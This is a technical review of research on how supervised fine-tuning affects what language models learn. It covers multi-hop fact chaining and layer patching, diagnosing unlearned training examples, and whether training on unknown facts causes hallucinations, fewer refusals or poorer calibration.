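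Fine-tuning explains only part of the gap. Shi's models answered only about half of two-step questions correctly even when they had learned the facts in pre-training. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the steps, its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 12.4% to 39.0%, so it had stored both facts in a usable form for many more questions than it could answer directly.

### Moving a stored fact to another layer

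A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates the token's hidden state. Dai and colleagues think that fine-tuning often leaves a new fact in layers where the model can recall it but can't use it for further steps. They looked for such facts with a method called self-patching. For the embryo question, it works like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the hidden state of "embryo" at every layer.
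2. Run the same question again, but at one layer (the target) replace the state of "embryo" with the one saved from another layer (the source).
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every combination of source and target layer.

The method adds no new information, because the replacement comes from the same model and the same question. Choosing the best combination for each question raised chaining accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and database. The most effective changes moved a state from an early or a late layer into a middle one.

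The researchers also repeated the scan after every epoch. In the Llama-3.1-8B runs that eventually succeeded at chaining, the unaided model answered only 12% of cases at the moment of memorisation, but patching some combination of layers restored the answer in 73%. As training continued, more combinations worked, until the model needed no patch. In the failed runs, the number of working combinations stopped growing before the model reached that point.

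### The limits of a best-layer test

The highest scores come from using the correct answer to choose a combination of layers for each question. A question counts as recovered if any combination gives the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, has 1,296 combinations. Pass@k similarly counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Dai and colleagues therefore call their score a diagnostic upper bound.

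One control replaced the hidden state with one from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy from 11.4% to 18.4%, while self-patching raised it to 54.2%. But the control always used the same layer as source and target, so it had 36 attempts per question, while self-patching had 1,296. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

Other evidence is harder to explain by chance. In about 500 failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B, patching the subject of the question scored 0.64 on average, while patching a random token scored 0.14. When the researchers also inserted the hidden state from the simple training question into the chaining question, mostly the same combinations of layers worked. The subject's hidden state therefore probably carries some useful information about the new fact.

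These results don't show that fine-tuning put the fact in the wrong place. Moving a late state back to a middle layer also sends it through the layers in between a second time. A two-step question may need that extra computation even if the model learned both facts in pre-training. Running the same scan on pre-training facts would help separate the two explanations.

### Why learning might stop too early

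Dai and colleagues attribute the failed cases to the shrinking loss. Once the model gives the trained answer with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero, so further training changes little and the fact stays where it is. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but the scans alone don't show that the shrinking loss is the cause.

The researchers turned the idea into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a second term to the loss, which pulls the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, $h_{\text{mid}}$, towards its state in a later layer, $h_{\text{late}}$:

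$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the middle state is pulled toward the later one. Training treats the later state as fixed, so only the middle state changes. This term doesn't vanish just because the model has memorised the answer. LRSD also doesn't rely on hindsight, because the developer chooses one pair of layers in advance and the finished model runs without patches.

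With $\lambda = 1$, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while recall of the trained facts stayed near 98%. The two Llama models gained only about two points. LRSD beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons between runs with the same random seed. Applying the pull to the tokens just before the subject brought no gain.

In a pilot experiment, pulling the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B towards an earlier layer also raised the model's accuracy, to 15.9%, so the benefit doesn't depend on bringing knowledge back from a late layer. LRSD's extra term acts from the first update, so the method doesn't directly test whether ordinary fine-tuning stops because the loss vanishes. Even with LRSD, all four models got more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

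## How can examples that were not learned be found after training, and the cause identified?

A fine-tuned model can score well on average and still get some of its own training examples wrong. Xue, Wang and colleagues call this incomplete learning in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, and propose a protocol for finding these examples once training has converged and assigning each one a cause. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that lacks a fact may need more text about it, while a wrong training answer needs correcting.

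### Flagging the failures

The researchers turn each training example into a multiple-choice question and ask the fine-tuned model that question five times. They flag the example as unlearned if the model's success rate is below 0.2. Across ten datasets, they flagged 15.3% of examples (±2.1).

The protocol flags an example only if the model gets it wrong all five times, because even one correct answer gives a success rate of exactly 0.2, which is not below the threshold. If the model picks the right option with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance of a flag is $(1-p)^5$.

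| Chance of picking the right option | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% (always wrong) | 100% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% (random guess among four) | 24% |
| 39% | 8% |
| 50% | 3% |

If a model learned nothing from an example and guesses among four options, the protocol will fail to flag the example about three times in four. The protocol mostly catches examples that the model consistently gets wrong, and tends to miss those whose answers the model simply doesn't know.

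The true share of unlearned examples could therefore be much higher than 15.3%. If the model guessed at random on every flagged example, the flagged examples would be only 24% of those it guessed on, and about 65% of the training set would be unlearned. That is an extreme case, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

Average accuracy gives a better estimate of the total. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share it knows is then

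$$\frac{ka-1}{k-1}.$$

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 85% on four-option questions implies that it knows 80% of the answers and guessed another 5% correctly. This calculation estimates how many examples the model hasn't learned, but not which ones.

### Choosing an option and producing an answer

Models can often beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the fact being tested. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro. Anyone who converts training examples into multiple-choice questions also has to write wrong options, and these may make the right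 one easy to spot.

The format can also produce false alarms. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open answers to the same questions about audio recordings. When partly correct open answers were excluded, models chose the right option in 56% of the cases where their open answer failed, and their open answer was good in 29% of the cases where they chose a wrong option. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option. The proportions may differ for text models, but both kinds of error can affect the protocol.

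Some false alarms come from the option letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models favour certain letters regardless of what the options contain. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the right answer in all four positions and found that some models avoid option D. If the right answer to a question is always in position D, such a model may fail the question five times for a reason unrelated to the fact.

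*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* guards against this by shuffling the options over eight runs so that each letter is correct exactly twice. A model that always picks the same letter then scores 25%, the average score from random guessing.

A developer who wants the model to produce answers should test it with open questions. A second model can compare each answer with the one in the training data. Chandak and colleagues compared this method with multiple choice on hard mathematics problems, measuring how closely each agreed with correct grading, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice errors gave the model credit for problems it couldn't solve.

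### Assigning a cause

Xue and colleagues sort unlearned examples into five causes:

| Cause | Main evidence | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The base model's accuracy on the underlying knowledge is not above 0.8 | 18.7% |
| Conflict with the base model | SFT shifts the output probabilities a lot, or the base model is confident in a wrong answer | 13.2% |
| Contradictory labels | Similar training examples have incompatible answers, or an answer is wrong | 14.1% |
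| Training order | The model loses what it learned early in training | 17.4% |
| Too little training | The model improves with further epochs | 14.6% |

The shares add up to 78%, so at least 22% of the unlearned examples have no assigned cause. If the protocol can assign two causes to one example, the unexplained share is larger. Missing knowledge is the most common cause, but it accounts for only about 3% of all training examples (18.7% of 15.3%).

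The test for missing knowledge is broad enough to include facts that the base model gets right half the time. The researchers use the narrower blind-knowledge rule to choose facts for continued pre-training.

#### Conflicts with the base model

One test for conflict uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let $P$ be the model's output probabilities before SFT, $Q$ its probabilities afterwards, and $M$ their average. Then

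$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if SFT changed nothing and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the two sets don't overlap. In the protocol, a value above 0.3 counts as a conflict.

This test can miss the most persistent conflicts because it measures how much SFT changed the model's answer, and in those cases the answer changes very little. Suppose the base model gives 90% to a wrong option, 4% to the right one and 3% to each of the other two. If SFT only lowers the wrong option to 80% and raises the right one to 14%, the divergence is about 0.02, so the test finds no conflict. If SFT swaps the original 90% and 4%, the divergence is about 0.49, but the model has now learned the example.

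The researchers' other, more direct test is to look for examples where the base model gives a wrong option a probability above a chosen threshold. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the same pattern in individual tokens and calls it a "confident conflict", where the model is nearly certain of the next token but the training data has a different one. These tokens often involve specific entities or errors in the data. The base model may therefore be right, so a confident disagreement is also a reason to check the training answer.

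#### Contradictory labels

Xue and colleagues look for contradictions within the training set using Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. When two examples are similar enough, they ask GPT-4 whether either is wrong. They delete wrong examples and, if both are right, put them in separate training batches. On a mixed set of question-answering data, deletion alone raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 82.3% to 83.8%, separation alone raised it to 84.5%, and doing both raised it to 85.1%.

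Similarity is a poor guide to conflicts between short factual questions. "Where is Benedict located?" and "Where is Benson located?" are almost identical, but they can have different answers without conflict. The judge then has to know both facts, and it is most likely to be wrong about obscure ones. This search also misses any wrong answer that resembles nothing else in the training set.

#### Training order

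When developers train a model on one dataset after another, later examples can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Some researchers call this left-side forgetting. They test for it by reversing the order of the datasets and checking whether the forgetting moves to the ones that now come first. This separates the effect of an example's position from the effect of its difficulty.

In a summarisation experiment, researchers measured how closely the model's summaries matched the reference text. The score was 0.41 on the first 10% of the training data and 0.61 on the last 10%. The researchers then shuffled the data and, every 500 steps, added more examples from datasets on which the model's accuracy had fallen. The score for the first 10% rose to 0.53, while the last 10% barely changed. But the added examples also gave the model more practice, so the change in order alone doesn't explain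 the gain.

*Hubble* (2025) provides independent evidence that order matters, although in pre-training rather than fine-tuning. Models trained on certain passages only early in the run remembered them less well than models trained on them late.

A developer who has saved copies of the model during training (checkpoints) can look for this kind of loss by comparing their answers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that between 6.4% and 56.1% of benchmark questions were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Some of these changes must be luck, especially when there are many checkpoints. A model that guesses on a four-option question at two checkpoints will go from right to wrong 19% of the time.

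Harmon and colleagues correct for such flips across a whole test. The share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is about 2%, so an observed loss of 10% would shrink to 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Even the corrected figure may include facts that the model still stores but no longer produces when asked.

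#### Too little training

The last cause overlaps with the first. Gekhman and colleagues' model lacked prior knowledge of the Unknown facts, and at the early-stopping point it had not trained enough to learn some of them. The cause assigned to those unlearned facts would depend on which test came first.

Xue and colleagues add epochs until validation performance stops improving, which raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1% on the tasks they studied. For unknown facts, this rule can end training too soon, as early stopping did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

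The researchers also treat the success of a remedy as evidence for the cause. This is a poor way to distinguish missing knowledge from conflict, because they use continued pre-training for both. Most of the other gains are between one and three points of average accuracy. In the paper's checklist, the researchers answered "no" when asked whether they reported error bars and made clear which figures came from a single run. A stronger test would apply each remedy to a random half of the examples with a given diagnosis and compare the two halves.

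### Searching the pre-training text

The protocol infers missing knowledge from a model's answers. With an open model, researchers can also check whether the fact was in its training text. Xue and colleagues did this for OLMo 2-7B with 35,000 SFT items:

1. They identified keywords and themes for each SFT dataset and retrieved the 100,000 most relevant snippets of training text.
2. They used Sentence-BERT to find the snippets closest in meaning to each item.
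3. They asked a GPT model whether those snippets contained the item's knowledge and, if so, whether they contradicted it.

| Type of SFT data | Not found | In conflict | Items searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 27.4% | 18.4% | 9,500 |
| General ability | 18.6% | 13.8% | 10,000 |
| Multilingual knowledge | 16.5% | 15.0% | 7,500 |
| Reasoning | 13.1% | 10.3% | 8,000 |
| All | 19.3% | 14.5% | 35,000 |

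The 19.3% is a share of all SFT items, while the 18.7% in the list of causes is a share of only the unlearned ones, so the first figure does not support the second. Unlearned examples with missing knowledge make up only about 3% of a training set, so most items that the search did not find must have fallen outside that group. SFT may have taught them, the model may have guessed the right option, or the search may have missed text that was there. The figures also come from different datasets and models, so the comparison is rough.

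The search could easily miss relevant text. For a dataset of 10,000 items, 100,000 snippets is only ten per item, and the researchers chose them for the dataset's general themes. A sentence placing Benedict in Hubbard County might not be among the snippets for a geography dataset. If the search misses 10% of the facts that are in the training text, a reported 19.3% would correspond to a true figure of about 10%. Researchers could measure this error by running the search on facts they have already located in the text.

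The search may also have covered the wrong text. Xue and colleagues describe OLMo 2-7B as trained on Dolma, a collection of 5 trillion tokens. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on the model, says the main training stage used a different mix of 3.9 trillion tokens. About 95% of it came from a web collection called DCLM-Baseline, and less than 3% from Dolma. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same mix. The researchers may have used "Dolma" loosely for the actual training data. If they searched Dolma itself, the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of what was missing from OLMo 2's training. A full search would also have to include data from the model's shorter second training stage, which added instruction data and question-and-answer pages.

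The GPT judge may wrongly accept a snippet that mentions both Benedict and Hubbard County without connecting them, or rely on its own knowledge when the snippet is unclear. It may also reject a snippet that states the fact indirectly. Even a perfect search can't show whether the model learned what the text contained.

### One example from flag to cause

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model for three epochs on a set that includes the Benedict question, and the protocol flags that question. The options are Hubbard, Cass, Beltrami and Wadena counties, and the model chooses Cass all five times.

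The developer first checks whether the format caused the error by shuffling the options, then asking the question without them. The model still picks Cass in every order and answers "Cass County" when there are no options, so the option letters did not cause the error.

The developer next checks the training answer in an atlas, which shows a Benedict in Hubbard County, Minnesota. But Nebraska also has a Benedict, in York County, so the developer searches the training set for other questions about a place with that name and finds none. If one had had the answer "York County", the two examples would have contradicted each other, and the remedy would have been to add the state to both questions.

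The developer then samples the base model, which names several different states but never "Hubbard County". When the question is multiple-choice, the model gives the four counties similar probabilities. These scattered answers suggest that the model lacks the fact, whereas a strong preference for Cass would have suggested a conflict. The model also doesn't produce the county when it continues an encyclopedia article on Benedict, which makes a recall failure less likely.

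Copies of the model saved after each epoch never answered the question correctly, so there is no sign that later training erased the fact. Most likely, the base model lacked the fact and three epochs were too few to teach it.

To confirm this, the developer needs more than one example. Suppose 300 flagged examples show the same pattern. The developer splits them at random into three groups and trains the base model again. For the first group, the developer adds documents stating the facts to a round of continued pre-training before SFT. For the second, the developer repeats each example in the SFT set as many times as such documents would have stated the fact. The third group gets no extra exposure. The developer then asks the trained model open questions about all 300 facts, in new wordings.

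If the model learns the first two groups about equally well and fails on the third, it mainly needed more exposure. If it learns only the first group, the documents supplied something that repeating the question and answer did not. If it fails on all three, the developer should check the training settings, such as a low learning rate or a limit on which parameters can change.

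## Does training on unknown facts make a model confidently wrong?

Training a model long enough to teach it new facts can make it get other facts wrong. The evidence for this is good, and there is also evidence that such a model declines fewer of the questions it can't answer. It is much less clear whether the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, and the most direct measurement suggests that it doesn't.

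### Known facts that the model gets wrong after training

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their model on Unknown facts alone. It answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early-stopping point and 25.8% after 50 epochs. No test question shared a subject or an answer with the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training. The results by category show where the loss occurred:

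| Test questions | Share of the test set | Correct with early stopping | Correct after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 23.5% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 25.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 17.7% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 33.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

After 50 epochs the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them reliably. The overall score understates this loss. Declines on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions lowered overall accuracy by 13.6 points, while small gains on the other questions raised it by 1.9.

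Long training alone does not cause this. Copies that trained for 50 epochs on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts lost half a point of accuracy or less. A copy that trained on WeaklyKnown facts fell from 39.2% to 35.4%, so the damage seems to grow as the training facts become less familiar.

To measure the effect across all their mixtures of known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues recorded the test accuracy after every epoch, along with the number of known and unknown training examples that the model answered correctly, $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$. With $|D|$ for the size of the training set, the straight-line relation that fitted best was

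$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5$, or about 40.6%, if the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half as well. The real model, trained on such a set, scored 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both estimates are too low, but the drop of about four percentage points is right.

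The drop in accuracy is only roughly linear in the share of Unknown training facts. Between early stopping and epoch 50, accuracy fell by 1.7 points when about a third of the training facts were Unknown, by 4.2 points when half were, and by 11.7 points when all were. Doubling the Unknown share from half to all nearly tripled the drop. Perhaps the known examples in a mixture help the model keep other known facts.

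### How far the damage spreads

The loss also reaches kinds of question that the training set doesn't contain. Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on seven relations that they had kept out of fine-tuning, such as who founded an organisation or wrote a book. They first dropped five other relations that were too close to the training questions. (Place of death, for instance, is too close to place of birth.) The same kind of equation fitted the results, with smaller effects:

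$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 3.0\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Accuracy dropped by up to 6 points on relations absent from the training set, compared with up to 14 points on relations in it. So a model that learns thousands of facts like where Benedict is located may get more questions wrong about who founded what.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that the errors depend on how the unknown facts are distributed across types. Its training data consists of biographies with four types of fact. The errors were most severe when every fact of one type was unknown, and they then appeared even on unrelated test sets. A dataset with a low overall share of unknown facts could therefore still do harm if those facts all belong to one type.

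The damage seems to have a limit. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. After full training, the copy trained on known facts scored 13.7 points higher than the other on similar questions and about 8 points higher on other factual questions that did not overlap with the training set. On MMLU exam questions, the two copies scored 67.1% and 66.7%. Gong and colleagues attribute this smaller gap to MMLU's different subject matter and format. The format alone might explain it, since the medical model described earlier also kept its multiple-choice scores but stopped producing many answers in its own words.

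### The fall of 15 points and its control

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar loss in Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them.

A second copy, trained only on known facts, held a level accuracy on the held-out facts throughout and finished at 95.8%, so the first copy's drop came from the unknown facts and not from fine-tuning itself. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with losses of 11–12 points.

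Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18–19 points in the two larger ones. Training only on known facts can also do harm. It cut the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model can barely recall, from about 16% to under 5%, while training on the mixture left it at about 14%.

The training sets in these experiments contain only short facts. Accuracy falls less with ordinary instruction data, where facts appear mostly in passing. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 79.5%, 7.4 points below the peak across all their runs on this data but only 2.6 points below where it started.

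### Lost or only harder to reach?

Gekhman and colleagues count a known fact as hallucinated whether the model has forgotten it or still encodes it and answers wrongly.

Gong and colleagues' results suggest that much of the loss comes from failing to retrieve facts the model still encodes. They retested their fully trained Llama models with solved examples, including written-out reasoning, in the prompt. The copy trained on unknown facts rose from 24.8% to 39.0%, while the copy trained on known facts rose only from 38.5% to 42.2%, shrinking the gap between them from 13.7 points to 3.3. A prompt can't restore facts that training has erased, so the first copy must still have encoded many of the answers it had stopped giving.

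This recovery is probably a little overstated, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the copy trained on unknown facts. The recovery also depends on the task. For models fine-tuned on MMLU questions, the same kind of prompt raised both scores but widened the gap between them from about 3 points to 13.

The distinction matters to a developer, who may be able to recover the correct answer with a better prompt, but not to a user who asks a plain question and gets a wrong answer either way.

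### Where early stopping makes unknown examples harmless

In Gekhman and colleagues' mixtures, Unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on the development set peaked. The researchers tested this by deleting the Unknown examples from each mixture and training a new model on the rest. With early stopping, the two models scored almost the same. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the Unknown examples did worse, and the gap grew with their share of the mixture. At the early-stopping point, that model had learned only a few of them, which is probably why they did so little harm.

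"Harmless" here means that adding unknown examples to a set of known ones does not lower the model's score. Replacing known examples with unknown ones still does. With early stopping, Gekhman and colleagues' model scored about six points lower after training on Unknown facts than after training on equally many MaybeKnown facts. Gong and colleagues found a larger gap at the early-stopping point, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.3% after training on unknown facts and 40.3% after training on known ones.

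The best time to stop training depends on the settings, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment it came after only one or two epochs. Developers need a development set with factual questions to find it, because a user preference score may keep rising while the model loses facts. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when the training set combines many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

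### Fewer refusals

None of this shows whether the model guesses more often on questions it could never answer. Becker and colleagues come closer to testing that because they count refusals. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on long answers from a public set of instructions and had another model split each answer into separate claims. They then checked which claims the base model could recall and built three versions of the training set with different shares of known claims.

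All three versions had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The researchers asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals out of 500 | Claims that were supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
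| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The models saw equally many refusals in training, so a lack of examples can't explain why two of them almost stopped refusing. More likely, they learned different rules for when to refuse. In the first version, the model refuses when it lacks the facts and answers when it has them. In the other two, it also has to make many claims about things it doesn't know, so a gap in its knowledge is no longer a reliable sign that it should refuse.

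The fall in supported claims is harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to write about obscure people is scored on an easier set. Suppose that, on the 286 people the 100% model wrote about, the 50% model made the same number of claims and did equally well. Only about 28% of its remaining claims would then need to be supported to give its actual overall rate. That is plausible for obscure people, so the 12-point difference in supported claims could come entirely from which people each model wrote about.

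Refusing also prevents some true statements. The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 false statements, compared with 6,500 for the 50% model, but it also made about 1,600 fewer true ones.

Becker and colleagues did not control the number of claims in each training answer. That number fell along with the share of known claims, because the researchers had fewer unknown claims to keep. Shorter training answers could affect how much the model writes, but a drop from 16.5 claims to 13.8 seems unlikely to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13.

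Nearly all of the change came between 100% and 50%. About 79% of the factual claims in the original training answers were known, and the experiment doesn't show what happens at that level. It also used only one base model and one dataset. On a broader test covering 500 entities, many of them without a Wikipedia page, the pattern was similar but weaker. Refusals fell from 97 to 45 to 22, and supported claims went from 84.7% to 78.7% to 79.0%.

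### Wrong answers that copy the training examples

An older experiment helps explain why the choice of examples matters more than the number of refusals. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that when a model lacks the fact in an example, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among such examples. If the model ignores the question, its best strategy is a "blind guess" based on those common answers.

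$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i} -\log P(s_i),$$

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and $s_i$ is the answer to example $i$. The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, training one model on each of two datasets. In the first dataset, the correct letters of the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% each for B and C.

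Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions with open answers and varied where "I don't know" appeared in the training set:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

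The last result agrees with what Becker and colleagues found two years later for long answers. In both cases, a fixed number of refusals helped only when the model could connect them to what it didn't know.

Early stopping probably doesn't prevent this kind of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues' half-and-half model answered every test question at the early-stopping point, including the third that the base model had never answered correctly. Its training set contained no refusals, and a model learns the format of its training answers in the first few epochs. A training set of only known facts would presumably teach the same habit if it also lacked refusals.

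### What "confident" means

A one-word answer can't express doubt, so a model that answers "Texas" when asked about Benedict sounds confident whether it gave Texas a probability of 90% or 5%. On unfamiliar questions, Kang and colleagues' first multiple-choice model spread its probability evenly across the choices, so it was often wrong but not confident.

Researchers measure confidence either by the probability a model assigns to its answer or by asking it how sure it is. They then check calibration, meaning whether the confidence matches the accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80%. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and calculates the expected calibration error,

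$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The error is zero if they match in every group.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used this measure to compare known and unknown training data. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, with a method based on SliCK. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known examples rose. Even replacing a fifth of the unknown examples with known ones made it worse.

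This appears to happen because training on known examples continues after the model has little left to learn from them. With known data, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together. Wang and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After 600 updates, the model scored 0.85 with unknown data and 0.77 with known data.

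This is the opposite of what "confidently wrong" would suggest, but it doesn't settle the question for facts like Benedict's location. The models had already been through instruction tuning, and practice on unknown science questions can help a model answer other science questions, whereas learning where one town is doesn't help it locate another. The effect also varied between tests. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one science test but worsened it on OpenBookQA itself.

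Studies of fine-tuning in general don't show a consistent effect on calibration either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration before and after SFT in 216 combinations of settings, for tasks where the model writes out its answer. Calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104, and the state of the model before SFT did not predict which. Some of the change was unrelated to the quality of the answers, since confidence also shifted with how closely a text resembled the training data.

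*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models when asked how sure they are. This suggests that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but it can't show that unknown facts are the cause, because the comparison doesn't vary how many of them are in the training data.

### Fewer refusals without more certainty

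Some papers call a model "confident" when it seldom refuses to answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. They report that the model "becomes more confident" and rarely declines to answer. In nearly all their runs, more facts moved to a less known category than to a better known one. When some answers appeared too often in the training data, the model tended to give them to other questions too, much as Kang and colleagues would predict.

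A model can stop refusing and still carry information about what it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) examined models that made up answers after SFT instead of expressing uncertainty. Linear probes on the models' hidden states could still separate questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Probes trained on the base model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining, and a few steps of further training on honest answers restored much of the lost tendency to express uncertainty. In these models, SFT had left the information largely in place and mainly changed how they used it.

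A direct test for facts like Benedict's location would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on known facts and another on equally many unknown facts, all with short answers. The test would compare the probability each copy gives to its wrong answers on the same held-out questions, both at the early-stopping point and after the copy has learned all its training facts. The later measurement matters because training keeps raising the probability of each training answer towards one. Wang and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy once a model had mastered its known examples, and the same could happen with unknown ones after enough epochs.

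## What causes the damage?

Training on unknown facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it has stored the answer. The new facts might use up the model's limited storage and push out older facts. Or they might interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. Kaplan and colleagues set out what each explanation predicts, and note that more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Prediction |
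|---|---|---|
| Habit | The model learns to answer without a basis | Unknown facts do similar harm whatever their subjects are called |
| Capacity | New facts take up space that older facts need | Losses spread over all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new ones |
| Interference | Learning about one subject changes the answers about similar subjects | Losses fall mainly on facts about subjects that resemble the new ones |

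### The habit of answering

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for the habit explanation in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to look the answer up. If an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks "Solo", the model learns to make things up, even though the training answer is correct.

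Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and distinguished two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise only that question and answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise from the example and learn to invent answers.

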